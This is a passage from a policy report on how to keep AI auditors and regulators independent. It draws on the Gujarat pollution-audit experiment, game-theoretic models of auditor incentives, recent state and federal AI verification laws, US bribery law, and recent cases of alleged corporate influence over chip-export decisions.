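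The engineers usually arrived within a couple of weeks of the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also visited some plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect the visits. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with what was probably true.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors had also favoured numbers just below the legal limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. For soot and dust from chimneys, auditors under the old rules placed 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Under the new rules, auditors placed 39% in that range and the engineers found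 14%, so some false reporting probably continued.

Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the new rules did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The firms also did not earn much more by being honest, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average.

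The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. A higher fee does little if a plant can still pay the auditor on the side and nobody re-checks the readings. Re-checks are weak if the auditor needs a reputation for leniency to win its next client. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

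Increasing government inspections had less effect. The same researchers sent recently retired staff of the regulator to some plants, which roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. A preliminary analysis in their companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found that these plants received more citations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from punishment.

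### What carries over to AI

A government could assign an auditor to an AI developer and pay it from a central fund, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. But it would have fewer auditors to choose from than the 42 firms that began the Gujarat experiment. If the government picked at random from only two or three qualified evaluators, the developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them.

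Re-checking is harder to copy for AI because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but the result of an AI test can depend on how evaluators word the tasks, which tools they give the model and how long they keep trying. Two evaluators can therefore get different answers without either being careless or corrupt.

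A bonus for matching the second evaluator could even do harm, because an auditor who finds a serious flaw that the second evaluator misses would look inaccurate and lose the bonus. The safest way to earn it would be to run only the obvious tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing its safety claims by different methods. Re-checks suit the first kind, since a second team can repeat the developer's test on the same version of the model. For open-ended testing, a regulator could instead plant a known weakness and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme of this kind by the economist David Rahman. Planting a weakness would work only if the developer didn't warn the auditor, which is hard to ensure if the developer has to help plant it.

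Evaluators have recently made some tests easier to trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with safety questions that nobody had used before. The encrypted questions and the model weights went into a protected part of Google's computers after both sides approved the code that would run there. AVERI couldn't copy the model, and Google couldn't read the questions in advance and train the model to answer them. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

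Another evaluator could repeat a test like this with the same questions. The design also weakens the objection that outside testing exposes trade secrets. But Google still had to agree to the test, and a fixed set of questions can miss some dangers.

An honest audit also needs consequences. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, so a bad reading threatened the whole business. A frontier developer facing a fine of $1 million might not change anything in response to an accurate report.

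### Why paying only for violations can fail

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how paying auditors for each violation they find, to make them look harder, can go wrong. In the model, the government licenses private regulators, who act as auditors, and every AI company must work with one.

An auditor chooses whether to be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs the auditor 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching a careless company, while a lax auditor catches nobody. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how careful to be. In the example that Bova and colleagues use most, the government has 1.2 units to offer for each company.

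It can offer this money as a bounty for each careless company caught. It can also use what Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", paying every auditor and taking the money back if the auditor misses a careless company. Their formulas give the auditor these profits:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant incentives, thorough auditor | Vigilant incentives, lax auditor |
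|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because a company that can see its auditor is thorough has good reason to behave. The auditor then finds nothing, so under the bounty it earns nothing but still has to pay for its staff and tools. It becomes lax, and the company becomes careless again. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because there is nothing to find while the company is behaving.

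Vigilant incentives pay the auditor for deterring carelessness. When companies respond to thoroughness, the thorough auditor keeps its 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2, while the lax one loses its payment. In general, the payment must be larger than

extra cost of being thorough / (1 − p²)

where p is the chance that a lax auditor catches a careless company. Here p is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough.

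The first two rows show the limits of this remedy. If companies are always careful, a lax auditor earns more than a thorough one, so auditors can become lax again. If companies are always careless, a thorough auditor loses money unless the payment exceeds about 2.8. A payment that large would speed up the move to safer behaviour, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous incentives also slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

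The government must also be able to discover violations that the auditor missed. If it discovers only a third of them, a lax auditor keeps its payment two times out of three, and the payment has to exceed 3 units instead of 1. Bova and colleagues recognise that their scheme needs a government that monitors AI companies itself. They find that such a market balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does. But their model matches each company with an auditor, so it leaves out the risk that a company will seek out a lax one.

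Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added the people who use AI. A developer can build a safe product or save money by cutting corners, a regulator can do its job or shirk, and users decide whether to trust the product. The regulator gets its funding when people use AI. Compared with shirking, doing the job properly changes its profit by

−c − x(1 − y)v

where c is the cost of effective regulation, x is the share of users who trust AI, y is the share of developers who follow the rules, and v is the cost of punishing one that doesn't. None of these numbers can be negative, so a regulator with any costs always gains by shirking. Heavier punishments for developers don't change this, because a regulator that shirks never imposes them.

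Alalawi and colleagues then gave regulators a reward, r, for catching unsafe developers, which changes the expression to

−c + x(1 − y)(r − v)

Suppose c and v are 1, r is 5 and half of users trust AI. Compared with a regulator that shirks, an honest one gains 0.6 if 20% of developers follow the rules but loses 0.6 if 80% do. The reward therefore shares the bounty's weakness of shrinking as more developers follow the rules. Alalawi and colleagues found that the reward can sustain some safe development, provided AI isn't too risky for its users.

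Their other remedy is to publish each regulator's record, so that users can refuse products overseen by a bad one. A regulator that shirks then loses its funding. Even if every developer follows the rules, a regulator does better by being honest as long as the funding from these users is greater than c. This might work for a chatbot that millions of people can stop using, but it can't protect anyone from a model that stays inside the company, because there are no outside users to refuse it.

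### What governments and companies have adopted

The term "independent verification organisation" usually means a private body that the government licenses to audit or certify AI developers. California adopted the idea in 2026 by enacting SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as Chapter 179 of the state's laws for that year, dated September 9, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the governor signed it. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, states that the bill failed, which contradicts the legislative record.

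The essay describes an earlier version of the bill that would have given certified developers some protection in court, through a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a court can consider an audit as evidence but can't treat it as conclusive.

California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for these organisations. No developer has to hire one. An organisation may charge the developer it assesses a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. This stops developers from paying extra for a clean report, but they can still hire a more lenient organisation the next year. Gujarat's old rules also included certificates and penalties for dishonest auditors, but they failed while plants could choose their auditors.

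A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. It bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would also have barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets auditors apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

Connecticut's law sets up a multi-year pilot. According to LawAI, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. With so few organisations, the state could watch each one closely, but losing even one would leave a large gap.

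Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, provides for annual audits. Models go out of date so quickly that a developer could train one, use it internally and replace it between two audits. An annual audit would therefore have to cover retired models and the records of how the company used them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. An opinion article in Accounting Today welcomes the idea but objects to developers paying their auditors directly. The bill would also require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent. These reports could reveal a pattern of leniency, but perhaps only after several bad audits.

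Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest of those made by developers because the developer would hire its own auditor without government licensing or rules on financial independence. A federal standards body would decide how safe a model has to be under Anthropic's plan, but would set only the audit methods under OpenAI's. An auditor under OpenAI's plan could therefore follow every approved method and still have to decide alone whether a result is acceptable. Fathom has an interest in this comparison because it backed SB 813, but a developer that can both choose the auditor and influence the standard does have two ways to get a clean report.

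The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would break its promise but not the law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators. An evaluator with year-round access can ask about a model months before its release and notice when staff stop talking about an incident. This is a clear advantage over an annual visit, especially for models that are never released publicly. But embedded evaluators work beside the people they assess and depend on their cooperation. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

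The results from Gujarat are more encouraging because auditors there became more honest when their incentives changed. This suggests that someone outside the company should decide embedded evaluators' pay and how long they stay. The evaluators would also need to be free to report problems to the government without first asking the developer.

### The case for private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets". As LawAI describes them, developers would have to pay for oversight by private regulators, which the government would license and hold to its safety goals. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposes a similar system called "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Both proposals respond to the problems that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and that detailed rules can become outdated before they take effect. Private organisations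 can hire specialists more easily and change their tests without waiting for a new law, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball compares laws that make AI developers publish safety plans to requiring companies to publish accounts that nobody audits. Walmart could announce its income, but investors would have no way to check it. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) adds that outsiders currently have no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. On this view, even an imperfect auditor would help.

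Defenders can also point out that an auditor who files a false report risks losing all its clients, though this deterrent is much weaker in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. Suppose each client is worth $1 million a year. An honest report will lose the auditor one client, while a false report will lose it all of them if the government finds out and withdraws its licence. An auditor with ten clients will then make more money by reporting honestly if the chance of discovery is above 10%. With only two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%.

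Competition among verifiers can help or hurt, depending on who chooses them. Verifiers chosen by the government compete to find problems, but those chosen by the developer have a reason to compete on price and leniency, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Having the government assign auditors would address this directly. The Gujarat researchers recommended that the regulator assign them at random every year. For AI, an agency could rotate the few qualified evaluators among the developers and let a company object only if an evaluator had a real conflict of interest, such as owning a competitor's shares. This would make the agency more important, so its choices would have to be public and hard for one official to influence.

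Pooled fees would let developers finance audits without paying their own auditors directly. The proposal in Tech Policy Press would set the fund at about 0.05% of developers' capital spending on AI, or $50 million for every $100 billion spent. AVERI's target of $13 million for two years comes to $6.5 million a year, so $50 million could support about seven organisations of that size for a year. The money would still come from the industry, but no developer could cut off a particular auditor by refusing to pay.

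LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance. An auditor that underestimates a danger may lose its reputation, but an insurer that does so may have to pay for the damage. An insurer therefore has a financial reason to examine a developer carefully and charge more for risky behaviour. In another article, LawAI notes that insurers also gain by reducing risk, because they can then offer cheaper policies and pay fewer claims.

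This reason is only as strong as the insurer's share of the loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $100 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. Safety checks that halved the risk would save society an average of $500 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not spend more than that on them. A higher limit would help, but few insurers could promise to pay for a disaster of this size.

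Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how the customers govern them or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. An insurer of frontier AI would need much the same access as an auditor, so someone would still have to inspect the models even if insurance were mandatory.

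Trout (2024) proposes that the government provide the cover instead. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a public programme and pay a fee that reflects their risk. Without a private insurer, the state could use the fee directly to reward precautions. Officials would still have to estimate the risk, and a developer could save a lot of money by persuading them that it was low. Trout acknowledges that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

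Public auditors would not depend on developers for fees or future contracts. Some governments already test models themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, has evaluated a model with its own private questions, according to MINT Research. But an agency may struggle to match the salaries developers offer, and its staff need access to unreleased models. Gujarat's extra inspections also suggest that independent inspectors may achieve little if nobody acts on their findings.

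A government could combine these systems by assigning private evaluators, paying them from a common fund and keeping a small public team to repeat some of their tests. The public team would not need to match the whole industry's expertise, since the Gujarat engineers repeated only one reading in five. But it would need a legal right to examine the same model version and records as the private evaluator, because otherwise the developer could still choose which audits anyone could check.

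## Bribes, gifts and lawful influence over officials

If a government assigns auditors and repeats their tests, developers lose some control over the audit and have more reason to influence the officials in charge. US law forbids some forms of influence and allows others, often depending on what the two sides agreed and when. Officials can also come to favour a company that has given them nothing.

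### Where US law draws the line

The main federal rule is the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* (section 201). A person commits bribery by corruptly giving, offering or promising anything of value to a federal official in order to influence an official act. Paying an official to neglect a duty, such as the duty to record a violation, is also bribery. An offer is a crime even if the official refuses it. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, and the fine can be three times the value of the bribe.

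Another federal rule lets courts fine offenders up to twice what they gained from a crime. The maximum fine for the imaginary developer that would lose $542 million from a month's delay would be almost $1.1 billion. California's maximum penalty for hiding the same problem without a bribe is $1 million per violation.

Unlike a bribe, a gratuity rewards an official act without corrupt intent to influence it. Giving a gratuity to a federal official can lead to two years in prison. Campaign contributions are lawful within legal limits, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a politician who accepts one commits extortion only if it came in return for an explicit promise of official action. A developer's staff may therefore donate to a candidate because she opposes mandatory audits, but not in exchange for her promise to vote against them. Lobbying is also lawful, but professional lobbyists must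 register and report on their work.

In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as an official act. Robert McDonnell, the governor of Virginia, and his wife accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his company's nutritional supplement. The gifts included a Rolex watch and about $20,000 worth of designer clothes. McDonnell arranged meetings for the businessman and contacted other officials about the studies. A jury convicted the couple, but the Court unanimously overturned McDonnell's convictions because the trial judge had defined an official act too broadly.

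Under the ruling, prosecutors must identify a specific matter that involves a formal use of government power, such as a hearing or a grant, and show that the official decided or acted on it, or agreed to do so. Setting up a meeting is not enough, but pressuring another official can be, as can giving advice that the official knows another official will rely on.

Approving a model or granting an export licence would meet this test, but introducing a developer to the head of a safety agency would not. A developer could therefore pay an official for the introduction without committing federal bribery, though the payment might break ethics rules. The Court worried that a broader definition would make officials afraid to help the people they represent. But access is valuable in AI policy, because the developer may be the only one at a meeting who knows what its model can do.

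State and local officials also matter, since states enforce the frontier AI laws and local governments approve many data centres. *Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned James Snyder, the mayor of Portage, Indiana, whose city bought five rubbish trucks for about $1.1 million. The seller paid him $13,000 the following year, which he said was for consulting. A jury convicted him of accepting an illegal gratuity, but the Supreme Court ruled, over three dissents, that the federal law used against him covers only bribes.

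Suppose a mayor approves a data centre, and its owner hires him as a consultant a year later. This is a federal crime under that law only if they agreed on the reward before he approved the project. If they did, it can be a bribe even though he was paid afterwards. Without an earlier deal, state and local rules apply, and these vary widely. Colorado allows its officials gifts worth less than $75, while Indiana leaves local governments to set their own limits.

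### A job, some shares or a donation

Suppose a federal safety official must decide whether a new model needs another month of tests. The developer could offer the official a job, shares in the company or a donation to their favourite charity. The table shows how federal law would probably treat each offer.

| Offer | Promised beforehand to influence the decision | Given afterwards as thanks, with no earlier deal | Unconnected with the decision |
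|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Bribe | Possibly an illegal gratuity | Lawful, but the official must stay out of matters that affect the company while discussing the job |
| Shares | Bribe | Illegal gratuity | Ethics rules may forbid the gift, and an official with more than a small holding must stay out of such matters |
| Donation to a charity | Bribe | Probably not an illegal gratuity | Usually lawful, though ethics rules may apply |

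Whether a charitable donation is legal can depend on its timing. Section 201's bribery provision covers a promise to give something to "any other person or entity", so a promised donation can be a bribe even if the official keeps nothing. The gratuity provision lacks those words and covers only what goes to the official. A developer could therefore probably thank an official lawfully by donating to a charity after the decision, as long as they hadn't discussed it before.

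Job offers are difficult to police because developers have good reasons to hire people who understand AI regulation. An official may also approve a model because she hopes the developer will hire her later, even if no one has mentioned a job. This involves no bribe, but it leads to the same lenient decision.

Other federal rules limit what she can do after leaving the government. She may never represent the company before the government on a specific matter she worked on as an official. If she was senior, she must usually wait at least a year before lobbying her old agency. But she can normally start work at once and advise her new colleagues behind the scenes.

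Section 201 also applies to people who act for the federal government without being its employees. A private evaluator working for a federal agency might therefore count as an official. An auditor working only for the developer normally would not, so prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud.

### Paying officials abroad

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which also figured in the Siemens case, makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. It covers US companies and foreign companies listed in the United States, among others. Since 2023, US prosecutors have also been able to charge the foreign official who demands or accepts such a bribe.

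A bribe to avoid an inspection can fall under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). A&O Shearman's *FCPA settlement tied to cartel bribes at U.S./Mexico border* (2026) describes a US agricultural company accused of having customs brokers bribe Mexican officials to bypass border inspections between 2013 and 2019. In July 2026 the company agreed to pay a penalty of almost $9.8 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets certain conditions. A developer that paid a foreign inspector to skip a safety check could face a similar case.

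Such a case has become less likely since February 10, 2025, when President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in enforcing the FCPA and a review of existing cases. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Justice Department then dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations and ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements early. The department issued new guidelines in June 2025 and lifted the pause. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), points out that prosecutions continued, contrary to some predictions.

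The law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, a jury convicted a former coal executive of bribing Egyptian officials, and two other people pleaded guilty in cases involving Mexican state companies. But the Securities and Exchange Commission brought no new foreign bribery cases in that period.

In May the Justice Department asked to drop charges against businessmen connected to the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, over an alleged $250 million in bribes for solar energy contracts. It argued that the case involved no criminal organisations, had no effect on US companies or national security, and was not egregious. By that reasoning, prosecutors might pursue a US developer that bribed a foreign official to hide a dangerous model, because national security would be at stake, but might not pursue one that paid a bribe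 to shorten a routine test.

The department also has a new policy of declining to prosecute companies that confess voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its gains. Balt, a French maker of medical devices, avoided prosecution this way in March 2026 and gave up $1.2 million. The policy follows Kaplow and Shavell's advice to reduce penalties for those who confess, but the reduction is worth less to a company that doubts anyone will catch it.

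A company can't assume that enforcement will stay weak, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. A bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren would extend this to ten years for foreign bribery. Other countries can also act. In April 2026, the European Union adopted a directive that covers bribery between private parties, and member states have two years to put it into national law. Such laws could apply to developers who bribe private auditors.

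### Fewer prosecutors at home

The United States has also lost many of its domestic corruption investigators. NPR's *How the Trump administration has undermined the fight against public corruption* reports that the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials, had about 40 full-time staff in January 2025 and two full-time attorneys by May 2026. Its open matters fell from 175–200 to about 20. These numbers come from current and former officials, and the department did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

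Trump has also pardoned at least 15 former elected officials and their associates who had faced corruption charges or convictions. The White House defended the pardons as a lawful use of his powers and said some recipients were victims of a politicised justice system. Whatever the reasons, a pardon lowers the penalty a corrupt official can expect.

Federal prosecutors in large cities can still bring complex corruption cases on their own. Prosecutors in smaller places relied more on the Public Integrity Section, which matters for AI because companies often build data centres outside large cities. States can prosecute bribery under their own laws, and a president can't pardon a state conviction.

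The Justice Department unit that handles espionage and illegal exports is shrinking too. It went from 45 prosecutors to 27 in a year and a half, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Admits ‘Unprecedented’ National Security Staffing Challenges* (2026). The department gave Congress these numbers and warned that the caseload was growing. The unit now has fewer prosecutors available for each chip-smuggling case.

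### The UAE chip deal

The best-known corruption allegations involving AI concern the export of chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In September 2025 The New York Times reported that two large deals had moved forward at the same time and involved some of the same people. In one, an Emirati state-backed firm invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The other would give the UAE access to advanced US AI chips. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

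Another transaction became public in early 2026. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, backed an investment company that agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump's son Eric signed the agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before the inauguration. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that $187 million of the first payment was allocated to Trump family entities. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42, an AI company that Tahnoon controls, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

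A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that any claim of a connection between the investment and chip policy was "100% false". The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that officials had briefed Witkoff on the G42 negotiations but that he had not taken part. Trump said in a November 2026 interview that he knew nothing about World Liberty's business and that his sons ran it.

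By late November 2026 nobody had established that the investment bought the chip approvals. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee alleged in June that the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after its investments, but their report did not establish that the decisions were made in exchange for the money. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in October by a shareholder of Circle, another cryptocurrency company. The suit alleges that the deals violated the constitutional ban on certain payments from foreign states, but no court has ruled that they did.

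Approving chip exports is clearly an official act, so a bribery case would depend on whether there was a deal, which can't be determined from the dates. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Good Morning America that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but that nobody outside could know. The government had legitimate reasons to want the UAE as an AI partner, and the Emirati investors could have expected the company to make money. Investigators would need messages or testimony showing what the two sides had promised each other.

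### Nvidia's donations

Two Democrats in Congress, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, are also asking whether money from Nvidia influenced the government's December 2025 approval of an arrangement for selling the company's H200 chips to China. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval* (2026), Nvidia committed $25 million to a new White House ballroom in October 2025, and another $1 million went to Trump's inaugural fund.

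Nvidia says that its support for the United States is independent of its business interests and that the money went to a nonpartisan trust. As in the charity example, the recipient was not an official, and a bribery case would require proof of a corrupt exchange. Nobody has charged Nvidia with bribery over the donations. Wyden and Neal can't compel anyone to testify until their party takes control of Congress in January 2027.

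The same inquiry covers Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. The Commerce Department suspended its own investigation at the Justice Department's request, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators. The Justice Department opened a criminal case. The press reports did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the suspension. Megaspeed denies transferring chips to China illegally.

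These cases show how hard it can be to prove or rule out corruption when officials have private business interests and a decision is worth billions of dollars, though none involves a developer paying an official to hide a model. Investigators would have even less evidence if a model were undeclared, because there might be no public decision to compare with the payments.

### Influence without a bribe

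A company that wants weaker rules can often get them legally. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That is less than 14 hours of the imaginary developer's revenue. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate in February 2026.

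Committees like these can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. They can also influence legislators without giving them anything. A politician who sees a committee spend millions against a colleague may drop a similar bill to avoid the same treatment. No federal bribery law covers this, and it would be hard to ban without restricting political speech.

Lobbyists can achieve a lot in the last weeks before a vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the tech industry's lobbying weakened SB 53. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the final act has no such requirement. This doesn't prove that the industry captured the legislature, because Scott Wiener had good reason to accept a law that Governor Newsom would sign. Newsom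 had vetoed Wiener's broader bill the year before.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US policy. The table lists the channels the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | Experts who mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | A company persuades legislators to discuss distant risks instead of current ones, or the reverse |
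| Advocacy | 13 | Its lobbyists argue for a higher compute threshold |
| Capture of academics | 10 | Researchers depend on it for funding or computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | It shares the test results that support its position |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous researchers |
| Capture of the media | 7 | Reporters soften their coverage to keep access |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals. None of the six channels they identified requires a bribe. Seventeen interviews can show which channels experts have noticed, but not how often those channels change a law.

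People also move between government, research institutes and developers. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues names 18 writers and advisers, and its notes show that six of them have since changed employers. Two went to the funder Coefficient Giving, and one each went to California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and another research institute. Dean Ball, the adviser who joined OpenAI, had proposed private governance of AI.

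These are ordinary career moves in a small field, and nothing suggests wrongdoing. The Carnegie report disclosed them, so readers can take them into account. Such moves can improve regulation, because someone who has worked for an AI developer may know which questions a company would prefer not to answer. But if most jobs in the field depend on developers or a few funders, officials and researchers may hesitate to offend them.

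Regulators also depend on developers for information. If a developer claims that a proposed test would take six months, an agency without experts or access to the model can't easily tell whether three weeks would be enough. Developers provide much of governments' access voluntarily, so an agency may treat a company leniently to avoid losing that access. This dependence would affect even an honest official with no hope of a job in the industry.

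### Capture through safety rules

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, worries that established companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. It bases this concern on an economic theory called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the same bans by selling alcohol illegally. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the largest developers the bootleggers.

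The argument is that competition threatens the largest developers, because quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023 and the technical lead has changed hands among five or six companies. New rules add fixed costs that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Legislators depend on the large companies for expertise, which lets those companies shape the rules. Public fear of AI makes these rules look like protection of the public, and all of this can happen even if everyone involved is sincere.

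Regulation can favor large companies over small ones. A report that costs $5 million would take 0.008% of the imaginary developer's $65 billion revenue but half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. SB 53 avoids most of this problem through its revenue test, so its costs fall mainly on the companies that would supposedly benefit from capture.

The lobbying also doesn't fit very well with the theory that large developers want strict rules to keep competitors out. The industry pushed to weaken SB 53, and OpenAI's president backed a committee that opposes strict regulation. Anthropic's spending fits the theory better, because Anthropic is a large developer that supports candidates who favour safeguards. But it may support them because it believes what it says about AI's dangers, and the spending alone doesn't show which motive is behind it.

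R Street's objection could strengthen if the thresholds stay fixed. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26 operations, and some will have far less money than today's leading developers. California plans to review its definitions every year, but large developers may then lobby for changes that suit them.

R Street would rely on private standards, insurers and competing private overseers, and it expects customers to abandon an overseer that gives false assurances. But private oversight can be captured too. The Gujarat experiment showed that competition can also reward lenient auditors when companies can choose who audits them. R Street mentions credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments, whose issuers were paying for the ratings.

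### Which safeguards would help

Governments use several rules to protect officials from improper influence. Each one addresses only some of the ways a developer might influence AI policy.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period before an official can join a company | Promised or hoped-for jobs | It can discourage experts from working for the government |
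| Disclosure of assets | Shares and business interests | Somebody has to check the forms and act on them |
| Public logs of meetings | Lobbying and private access | Officials can leave out informal conversations |
| Rotation of inspectors | Long relationships with one company | New inspectors know less about the models |

A cooling-off period lowers the value of a future job but rarely eliminates it. If an official could earn $800,000 a year more at a developer and expects to work there for four years, the job is worth an extra $3.2 million. A one-year cooling-off period would reduce that to $2.4 million, which is still a strong incentive. A longer ban would deter more officials from doing favours, but it would make government jobs less attractive to the researchers an agency needs.

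Asset disclosure can reveal a conflict without ending it. Trump's disclosure form for 2025 showed more than $1.4 billion in income from his family's cryptocurrency ventures, and he kept his stake in World Liberty. Ethics officials also need to check the forms. Democratic senators Warren and Murphy wrote in November 2025 that almost two dozen forms in a White House database, including Witkoff's, lacked an ethics official's signature. Requiring safety officials to sell their shares in AI companies would be stronger than disclosure alone.

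Meeting logs would help outsiders see which companies influenced a rule. Federal lobbying reports name the agencies that lobbyists contacted but not the individual officials, whom a log could identify. A log would be most useful if it also recorded what the company asked for. It is unlikely to expose a bribe, because people making an illegal deal won't write it down, but investigators can use it to see who met shortly before a surprising decision.

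Rotating inspectors makes multi-year corruption, like the alleged Mexican border scheme, harder because the developer has to make a new deal with each replacement. Like random assignment of auditors, rotation works less well if only a few people are qualified to inspect frontier models. Assigning two inspectors from different agencies would help because a developer would have to corrupt both.

None of these rules addresses political spending or a regulator's dependence on developers. Naming a political committee's donors lets voters judge its motives but doesn't reduce its influence on politicians who fear its spending. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for researchers. An agency that can test a model itself doesn't have to accept the developer's account of what is dangerous or practical. It also needs a legal right to see the model,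 so that a company can't punish a critical report by withdrawing access.

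## Secret projects run with government backing

A legal right to inspect a model does little good if the officials with that right want to keep the model secret. A president or an intelligence agency could join a developer in hiding it from Congress, the courts, other agencies and the public. The developer would not have to bribe anyone, because the government could classify the evidence. US rules forbid officials to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders would have to see the information to notice a violation.

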